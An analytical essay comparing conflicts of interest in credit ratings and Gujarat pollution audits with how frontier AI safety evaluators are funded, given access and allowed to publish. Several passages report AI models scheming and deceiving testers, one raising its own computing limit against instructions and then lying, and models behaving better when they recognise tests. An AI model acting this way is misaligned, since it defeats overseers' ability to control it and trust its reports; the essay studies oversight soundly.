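Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Companies that issue bonds want high ratings because investors then accept lower interest rates. Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, while its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used that four-year gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. Any general change in the bond market should have affected both agencies, so it would not explain why S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's.

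The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The higher ratings cut the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, a saving of about $51,000 a year at the time. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with greater potential conflicts of interest, which the published version (2012) identifies as those with higher expected fees or lower credit quality.

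Nobody assigned the payment systems at random, and S&P could have changed something else in 1974. The comparison with Moody's does not show which ratings were correct. S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid, in which case the switch made its ratings more accurate. But it is hard to see why S&P would have corrected only its ratings of the bonds where pleasing the issuer was worth most. The evidence that payment affected the ratings is good, but the evidence that it made them wrong is weaker than in Gujarat, where the researchers had their own measurements.

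### Reputation and repeat business

An assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client, but may also have a reason to be accurate if reports are worthless once readers stop believing them. Evidence on which incentive is stronger is mixed.

Covitz and Harrison (2004), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, compared rating agencies' motive to protect their clients with their motive to protect their own reputations. They used about 2,000 rating changes to test whether the bond market anticipated downgrades. An agency that protected its clients might delay bad news, and bond prices would then tend to fall before the rating did. They concluded that concern for reputation dominated.

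This does not necessarily conflict with the 1974 result, because an agency could downgrade a company promptly when it got into trouble even if its initial rating had been a fifth of a category too high. Covitz and Harrison also wrote before the financial crisis of 2008, when highly rated mortgage securities failed on a large scale. Jiang and colleagues cite two later studies of mortgage-backed securities with results similar to theirs.

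Other work on ratings suggests that the amount of business at stake matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Griffin and Tang of a single agency, in which the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team with closer links to the business side.

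According to an article on VoxEU, a rating agency can care about its reputation without caring whether its ratings are reliable. For instance, an agency that copies its rivals will look no worse than they do when all of them are wrong.

In Gujarat, auditors could profit from a reputation for either leniency or accuracy. Most factories wanted a lenient auditor, but a few accurate auditors stayed in business. In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo and colleagues measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms working for ordinary factories. Fifteen reported less pollution, on average, than the re-checks found, and the difference was statistically significant for seven. The worst firm understated pollution by 1.5 standard deviations, while the best showed no bias.

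An auditor at the 75th percentile for accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, although with so few audit firms this could be chance. Factories that hired accurate auditors also faced fewer costly penalties. Duflo and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that cleaner factories paid extra for an auditor the regulator trusted. The head of the pollution board said the board knew which auditors were good and which were bad.

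Concern for their reputation therefore made auditors less lenient towards clients with little pollution to hide, but dirtier factories could still hire other auditors. It had little effect on the average report, since auditors in the ordinary system still falsely reported compliance for 29% of readings.

The audit firms also sold environmental consulting. In 2010, 44% of ordinary factories hired a consultant, at an average of about 34,000 rupees, which was more than an audit cost. An auditor could therefore have a financial reason to please a factory's managers even if someone else paid for the audit.

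### Whether changing the payer is enough

Among these studies, the S&P switch comes closest to changing only the payer, and it moved ratings by a fifth of a category. The Gujarat package removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance, but besides the payer it changed who chose the auditor, the size of the fee and the chance of exposure. The two effects are measured on different scales, and the Gujarat audits had more room to improve because they were so poor to begin with. Still, the results give no reason to expect that changing the payer alone would achieve as much as the whole package.

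A new payer may also want something other than accuracy. Fazeli (2020) studied Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations often require financial institutions to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so investors who want high yields can benefit from generous ratings too. In this case, the payer's interests matter more than whether the payer is the company being assessed.

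Governments that followed the Gujarat experiment have been quicker to change who chooses the auditor than who pays. Gujarat began to require random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the board also adopted a predetermined fee. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also requires random assignment nationally, but leaves the amount of the audit fee and how it is paid to later guidelines. Its rules list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, among an auditor's tasks, which seems to conflict with random assignment. If the guidelines let companies negotiate the fee below the cost of measuring, even a randomly assigned auditor will have a reason to skip the readings.

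## Who pays for AI safety evaluations, and on what terms

The auditors in Gujarat reported falsely when factories chose them and paid them too little to do the work, and nobody re-checked their readings. To judge whether AI evaluators work under similar conditions, readers need to know who hired each one and on what terms, but developers publish only part of this information.

### What system cards leave out

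*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, mapped 519 evaluations to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Organisations outside the developers ran about 166 of the evaluations, or roughly two per system card. The same outside organisations recur across developers, and some take money from developers whose models they help to test. Overall, the funding comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and is more concentrated than chance would produce.

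The 166 outside evaluations represent far fewer than 166 independent opinions because so few organisations carried them out. Similarly, two groups of co-authors wrote 11 of the 14 industry-linked alcohol reviews.

The map includes only what evaluators and funders disclose, and it starts from system cards. If a developer commissioned five outside evaluations and cited three in its system card, the map would omit the other two. It therefore can't show whether developers prefer to cite reassuring evaluations.

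Some developers do not name their outside evaluators, so readers cannot look up the evaluators' other clients or funders. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, looked at eight developers' models from 2025. Google DeepMind paid its outside evaluators for their time but did not identify them, and xAI said it had commissioned outside tests but did not say from whom. The comparison lists no outside evaluators for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

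Contracts can also keep an evaluator's fee secret. In November 2025 OpenAI published sample extracts from its agreements with evaluators, including a clause that makes the terms of the agreement confidential. That clause appears to bar any evaluator bound by it from telling readers its fee without OpenAI's permission.

### Testing before release

OpenAI chooses the organisations that test its models before release. It says that it offers all of them compensation and that this never depends on the results. The evaluators use their own methods to test for a particular danger, such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. But under the sample contract, their results are OpenAI's confidential information, and they need written approval before they publish anything.

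OpenAI has the final say over what appears in the system card. It says it reviews evaluators' own publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved separate reports by METR, the security company Irregular, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers. According to the Future of Life Institute, evaluators may also publish without approval if they run their tests on the released model. This is useful, but by then OpenAI has already decided to release the model. Evaluators using the public version also lack the special access that some get before release, such as access to a version that answers harmful requests.

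A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, but an evaluator may still want to be hired again. Suppose it expects a 90% chance of being rehired after each job. It can then expect ten jobs on average, counting the first. If a reputation for alarming reports cuts the chance to 80%, it can expect five. These figures are invented, and the published terms contain no evidence of a developer dropping an evaluator for harsh findings. But even if every contract is fair, a slight preference for lenient evaluators could halve the work a harsh one can expect.

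Google DeepMind's arrangement gives evaluators less say over the reports. They chose their own methods for testing Gemini 2.5 Pro, but company staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports, so the company had little need for a right to redact them.

An evaluation can depend heavily on the developer even if the developer doesn't pay for it. METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version for the system card. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. If Anthropic had chosen its evidence selectively, METR would have had limited means of noticing.

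SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's policy implies that the company offered SecureBio compensation, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether SecureBio accepted.

Kalkar and colleagues list very short deadlines among the obstacles for outside evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute, the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before release was two to three weeks at OpenAI and three to five weeks at Google DeepMind. An evaluator with two weeks may honestly report finding no dangerous ability, when two months would have revealed one. The developer then gets a favourable finding without pressuring the evaluator, much as a Gujarat factory could get one by paying its auditor less than the readings cost to take.

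### The September pledges and Anthropic's evaluators

Most outside evaluators had no access to developers' live internal systems until autumn 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. That summer, an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made this lack of access hard to ignore. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

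In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and named METR as an example. He wanted the evaluators to check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September.

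Anthropic's first named partner, the consultancy Accenture, was a paid one. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work, a figure that does not represent Accenture's fee.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from government. Anthropic says neither source exists yet. Stanciuc adds that Accenture is the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

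The two companies therefore have several reasons to stay on good terms. Accenture gets evaluation money from Anthropic, relies on its software, and earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI. The Gujarat auditors who sold consulting to factories were in a similar position. But Accenture is so large that the evaluation fees are probably a small part of its income, and it could afford to lose them. Anthropic also has a reason not to offend Accenture, which is a major customer.

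In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. Anthropic said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's position is awkward by that standard, as is that of any evaluator that needs the developer's office space, equipment and continued permission to do its work.

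EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories of sensitive information agreed in advance, but it decides whether a given passage falls within a category.

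METR describes a wider redaction right in two reports published on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could remove any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings relied significantly on the missing material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on the same terms. These terms may differ from the October account because separate agreements covered the work, or because one account is simplified.

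METR could share its broad conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. This is believable, because the assessment concerned how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. But readers can't check the redacted evidence themselves and have to trust that it supports METR's conclusions, which makes METR's independence more important.

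### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's earlier safety framework left decisions about outside testing largely to the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored it 25% on external replication of its evaluations, because it provided for replication only as part of a deeper assessment that an internal safety group could request.

In September 2026 OpenAI set out principles for outside assessors, including time for developers to fix problems before the findings are published and a right to request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible if a report reveals a weakness that attackers could use. But it also means the public may first hear of a fault alongside news that the company has fixed it, which reflects better on the company than the evaluator's original finding.

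On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The programme's rules cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. It takes no fee, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides equipment and temporary workspace. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

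Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to two restrictions. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its testers and a released one did not, its public report could therefore include only the result for the released model. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full version, so the finding would still reach someone with authority over the company.

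Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This and several other terms appear in Mowshowitz's commentary, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

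METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models.

Goodfire's work is harder to class as an outside evaluation. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers to use in improving safety, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. According to a report by The Information, cited in the commentary, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that its client might want to buy has more at stake than its fee.

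The table brings these terms together. "Unclear" marks a point that the published accounts above leave open.

| Engagement | Who chooses the evaluator | Fee or free computing | Who sets the scope | Who can redact or delay publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tests before release (2025 terms) | OpenAI | OpenAI offers fees or credit to all; some decline | OpenAI picks the risk area, evaluators the methods | OpenAI must approve publication |
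| SecureBio for OpenAI | OpenAI | Offered; unclear if accepted | Biological risks; details unclear | OpenAI, if its 2025 terms apply |
| SecureBio for Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | Fee | Evaluators choose the methods | Google DeepMind writes the reports |
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | No fee; free access to the model | Unclear | Anthropic could edit the summary |
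| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | No fee; equipment and workspace | Unclear | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Accenture inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic pays | Unclear | Unclear |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Four agreed questions, with limited access | OpenAI can request redactions |
| Goodfire inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
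| METR inside OpenAI | OpenAI | No fee | One training run; METR sets priorities within it | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | No fee; free computing and equipment | OpenAI's alignment tests; OpenAI decides on further access | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

In every row, the developer chooses the evaluator, and where the accounts describe publication terms, it also keeps some control over what is published. Fees vary much more than these terms do. The terms have improved in one respect since OpenAI's 2025 contract, which required written approval for any publication. METR, in its work with Anthropic, and Apollo and Transluce, in their work with OpenAI, can now tell readers when missing material affects their conclusions. This makes it harder for a developer to remove an awkward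 finding unnoticed.

### Whether evaluators can talk to employees

Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

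OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask, but an employee who wants to report a problem without the company's knowledge would still have no approved way to do so.

Any such employee would also have had in mind OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety employees, amid an accusation that researchers had shared information with METR. The three later said they were worried that the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, later wrote that the company wanted to "quietly walk back" an awkward overpromise.

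Both accounts could be true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule and still be right that the company is going back on a commitment. Someone whose job is to help evaluators has to share some information with them, so whether any sharing was misconduct depends on what was shared and whether the person had permission. Even if the dismissals were fully justified, they gave OpenAI's remaining staff a reason to be careful about what they say to an evaluator.

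### Ties that are not fees

METR has attracted the most criticism for its connections to AI companies, partly because it discloses them. It has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this statement and argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to stand aside.

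Accountants work under stricter rules, and Gyges's proposal that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest seems reasonable. But few people understand the most advanced models, and many of them have worked with or lived near one another. An evaluator with no social ties to the companies might have less expertise. The experiments on forensic experts suggest that simply being on one side can sway an assessor's judgement, so friendship with the people being assessed could plausibly do so too. None of the critics shows that friendship has changed a METR finding.

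Gyges also objects to METR accepting free credit for running models, because developers sell that credit, and estimates that it is worth millions of dollars. How much this matters depends on how METR uses the credit. METR keeps nothing from credit it spends on testing the donor's model, just as a food inspector doesn't profit from the sample. But credit it spends on other research replaces money it would otherwise have to raise, so losing that credit would hurt METR.

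Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that this money has totalled about $336 million since 2017, or 30 to 40% of all tracked AI safety funding. Coefficient itself has said that the field needs more funders.

Gyges traces links between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient, which funded the Alignment Research Center, the organisation METR split off from. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR appears to have mostly ended its direct financial tie to Coefficient, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had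 funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected Coefficient's money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

In a social media post, Bass (2026) claims that Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock and that METR is therefore "on Anthropic's payroll". The valuation is unverified. Even if it is correct, the conclusion does not follow, because a grant from a foundation that owns shares in a company is not a payment from that company. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies.

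A rough calculation suggests that the incentive is also weak. If the $7.7 billion figure is correct and a harsh METR report lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, the foundation would lose $77 million. If it gives away 5% of its assets each year, its grants would fall by about $4 million a year across all its causes, and METR would lose only a small part of that.

It is also unclear in which direction such a funder would bias an evaluation. A drinks company wants favourable findings about alcohol. A foundation that owns Anthropic shares may welcome favourable findings about Anthropic, but it funds AI safety work because it thinks AI is dangerous, and alarming findings would support that view. Bass accuses the same network of both protecting Anthropic and promoting fear of AI. Those motives would distort an evaluation in at least partly opposite directions, so shared philanthropic funding gives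 less reason than a developer's fee to expect overly favourable findings.

Dependence on access is a more direct pressure. Gyges points out that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and that METR's staff know this. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors. METR has about 35 people and a reputation that rests on seeing what others cannot, so exclusion by a leading developer would be a heavy loss, whether or not the developer paid it a fee.

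METR has so far been willing to publish unwelcome judgements, including its November view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of the company's own early-warning thresholds. Anthropic has publicly promised to let evaluators in, so ending METR's access after such a report would embarrass the company. The risk of embarrassment best protects well-known evaluators, whose removal journalists would notice. The evaluators that Google DeepMind pays but does not name lack this protection, because the public would not know if they were dropped.

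## What outside AI evaluators have reported, and what readers were shown

No published study appears to compare how often commissioned, invited and unsolicited evaluations of the same AI models reach favourable findings. AI therefore has no equivalent of the count of 60 alcohol reviews, and any figure for a sponsorship effect in AI safety evaluations comes from another field.

The closest evidence is a series of reviews in which METR judged Anthropic's own claims about risk. METR takes no fee from AI companies, and it read material that Anthropic kept from the public, so its reviews give some idea of how far the public evidence differed from the private.

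### Five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

| Published | What Anthropic had assessed | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that the risk was low, with one main disagreement |
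| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Main disagreement: the model may have recognised some tests as tests |
| May 2026 | AI doing AI research | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | The risk was probably low, but the report was not good enough to rule misalignment out |
| November 2026 | AI doing AI research | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

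The series began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In March, METR (2026) raised the problem of evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, Anthropic's tests will make it look safer than it is.

The May review was the most critical of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR (2026) thought the results were weak evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

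Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The first reason will stop applying as models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

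It is unclear whether a count like Golder and McCambridge's should treat such a review as favourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised it in a heading as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. The review would count as favourable if researchers coded only its verdict, but unfavourable if they coded whether the evidence supported that verdict. Coding choices mattered in the same way for the reviews of artificial sweeteners.

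All five reviews also come from one evaluator looking at one developer. In the alcohol data they would count as a single network, so they are not evidence of what unpaid evaluators do in general. They do show that an evaluator can depend on a developer for access and still publish sharp criticism of it more than once.

### Where the private evidence was less reassuring

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report. The examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

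Something similar happened in November. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

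The public sentence was not false on that indicator, since 1.97 is less than two, but most people who read "not yet by a factor of 2" would not guess 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The Associated Press reported that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

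In both cases the public version was more favourable to the developer than the private one, and the outside evaluator said so. Two cases are too few to show a pattern. Still, the favourable slant that METR found was already in Anthropic's own report before any outside evaluator wrote about it. A comparison of paid and unpaid evaluators would not detect that slant, because both would be responding to the same report.

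### What the November assessment found and left out

In its longer November report, METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI. For about 11 weeks, METR's staff studied internal data and interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They also estimated that the past year's progress on benchmarks matched that of the previous two years combined.

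Chan and Huamani list several of METR's doubts. The speed-up might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, and messier work might not have accelerated as much. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest figure look bigger. METR's staff confidently ruled out growth in training computing power as the cause. They guessed that AI itself explained much of the change, but they did not all agree.

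Readers can't weigh these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The redactions also limited how precisely METR could state its estimate. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A second team might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

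Anthropic could redact anything in the October review and even veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed some wording and a point of method, but none of their conclusions. Far more evidence was removed from the November assessment, even though METR had sole control of its conclusions. No one could have predicted this difference from the contracts alone. It probably arose because the October review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November assessment drew on data about how the company does its research, which a competitor could use.

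An evaluator with deep access may therefore publish less of its evidence than one with shallow access, but this trade-off is not universal. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report notes otherwise, no company redacted anything important to the conclusions.

Redaction is only one limit on what such a report can establish. Brinsa points out that for the November assessment METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received the unreleased models to test. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and placed the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, which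 they do not think is feasible yet. An evaluator's verdict that risk is low thus depends partly on the developer's honesty, whether or not the developer pays for the evaluation.

### Which finding would Anthropic have wanted?

The November finding is harder to classify as favourable or unfavourable to the developer than findings in the alcohol dispute, where the industry's preferred answer is clear. It is bad news for safety, because research that speeds itself up could advance faster than people's ability to control it. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, and investors might be pleased that its products were improving twice as fast as before.

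It is not obvious whether an evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic should have raised or lowered the estimate. Anthropic's executives had mixed motives, since Dario Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down. Researchers studying sponsorship bias in AI would have to decide in advance which result counts as favourable for each kind of evaluation. This is easy for tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, because no developer gains from a high score. It is harder for tests of hacking or research ability, because the same score can worry regulators and attract customers.

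### Bad news in system cards, and the missing total

Developers have published outside evaluators' unfavourable findings in their system cards. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 before the model's release in May 2025, and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic included that advice in the system card. A month earlier, OpenAI's system card for its o3 and o4-mini models included Apollo's finding that both could deceive people in pursuit of a goal. In one test, a model raised its own computing limit after Apollo told it not to, then lied about having done so.

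It isn't clear whether Apollo charged for either evaluation. OpenAI offers compensation as standard, so the OpenAI work counts as commissioned unless Apollo declined. If Apollo did take a fee, it still reported an unwelcome finding. But the Claude finding was about a version that customers never used, and Anthropic reported that later training had largely fixed the problem, so Anthropic had little to lose by publishing it.

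The purpose of an evaluation also affects how often it produces unfavourable findings. METR's staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found new vulnerabilities both times, as expected when skilled people spend three weeks looking for weaknesses. If developers paid some evaluators to attack their safeguards and invited others to review their arguments, the paid group could easily report more unfavourable findings, whether or not the fee affected anyone's judgement.

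Nobody can calculate a rate from such cases, because the total number of evaluations is unknown. Suppose outside organisations complete 100 commissioned evaluations, of which 60 are favourable, and developers publish 90% of the favourable ones and 30% of the rest. Readers then see 54 favourable findings and 12 unfavourable ones, so 82% of the published findings are favourable. The 12 unfavourable findings would look like good evidence of openness, even though developers had not published another 28.

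Publicity can instead favour alarming results. Journalists are more likely to write about a model that lied to its testers than about one that passed. A developer may also publish an alarming result to show that it takes safety seriously, or that its model is powerful. A reader who remembers five alarming cases from the news therefore knows almost nothing about how common such cases are.

### The best of 27

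A developer can also get a flattering result from honest evaluators by running many tests and showing only the best one. The clearest documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models rather than a safety test. It shows people answers from two unnamed models, asks which is better, and scores each model from the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, documented that Meta privately tested 27 variants there before releasing Llama 4.

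Suppose all 27 variants were equally good, and their scores differed only by chance. On average, the best score would still be about two standard deviations above the mean. Most of this gain comes from the first few attempts:

| Equally good variants tested | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) approximate the gain more simply as the standard deviation times √(2 ln *N*) for *N* attempts. This overstates the gain at these sizes, giving 2.6 standard deviations for 27 attempts. They also cite Singh and colleagues' simulations, in which testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points. A model rated 50 points above another on the Arena's scale should win about 57% of the votes between them.

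Real variants differ in quality, so some of the selection is legitimate. A company that tries 27 variants and releases the best one has improved its product. The chosen variant's score will still usually be too high, because when variants are close in quality, the top score tends to be partly due to luck.

In a safety evaluation, the developer would want the lowest danger score. Suppose a model's true score is one standard deviation above the threshold at which extra safeguards are required. A single honest evaluation would put it below the threshold about 16% of the time. If the developer commissioned five evaluations and published only the lowest score, readers would see a score below the threshold 58% of the time, even if all five evaluators worked carefully and reported their results truthfully.

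The distortion could be worse than chance alone implies. Evaluators differ in how well they elicit a model's abilities, so the lowest score may come from the team that tried least or had the least time. If one competent team gets a model to complete a dangerous task, the model can do it, even if four other teams fail. The highest of the five scores is therefore usually the most informative, and the developer has the most reason to leave it out.

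No one has documented a developer doing this with safety evaluations. But outsiders would have trouble discovering it where evaluators must keep their results confidential. The Arena case became known because researchers could study a public ranking that many companies used.

### FrontierMath and a late disclosure

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI paid for it, but Epoch did not disclose this until 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was funding the work. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder to be open with the mathematicians.

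OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on them, and that Epoch was keeping some problems back to check scores independently. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10%. This result does not prove cheating, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computation, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems.

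Epoch published the lower score even though OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which counts against the idea that the funding stopped it from reporting unfavourable results. The failure was in disclosure, because for about six weeks anyone who looked up FrontierMath's funding would have found no mention of OpenAI. A study that sorted evaluations by their published funding statements would have put both the benchmark and the Dutch Beer Institute's paper on alcohol funding in the wrong group.

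### A simulation of a paid evaluator

Dave and colleagues, at Stanford and the University of British Columbia, built a simulated market in which six AI companies compete for customers over 40 monthly rounds. The companies decide how to spend their budgets, an evaluator publishes the companies' scores, and customers choose products based partly on those scores. The simulation also includes funders, a regulator and the press.

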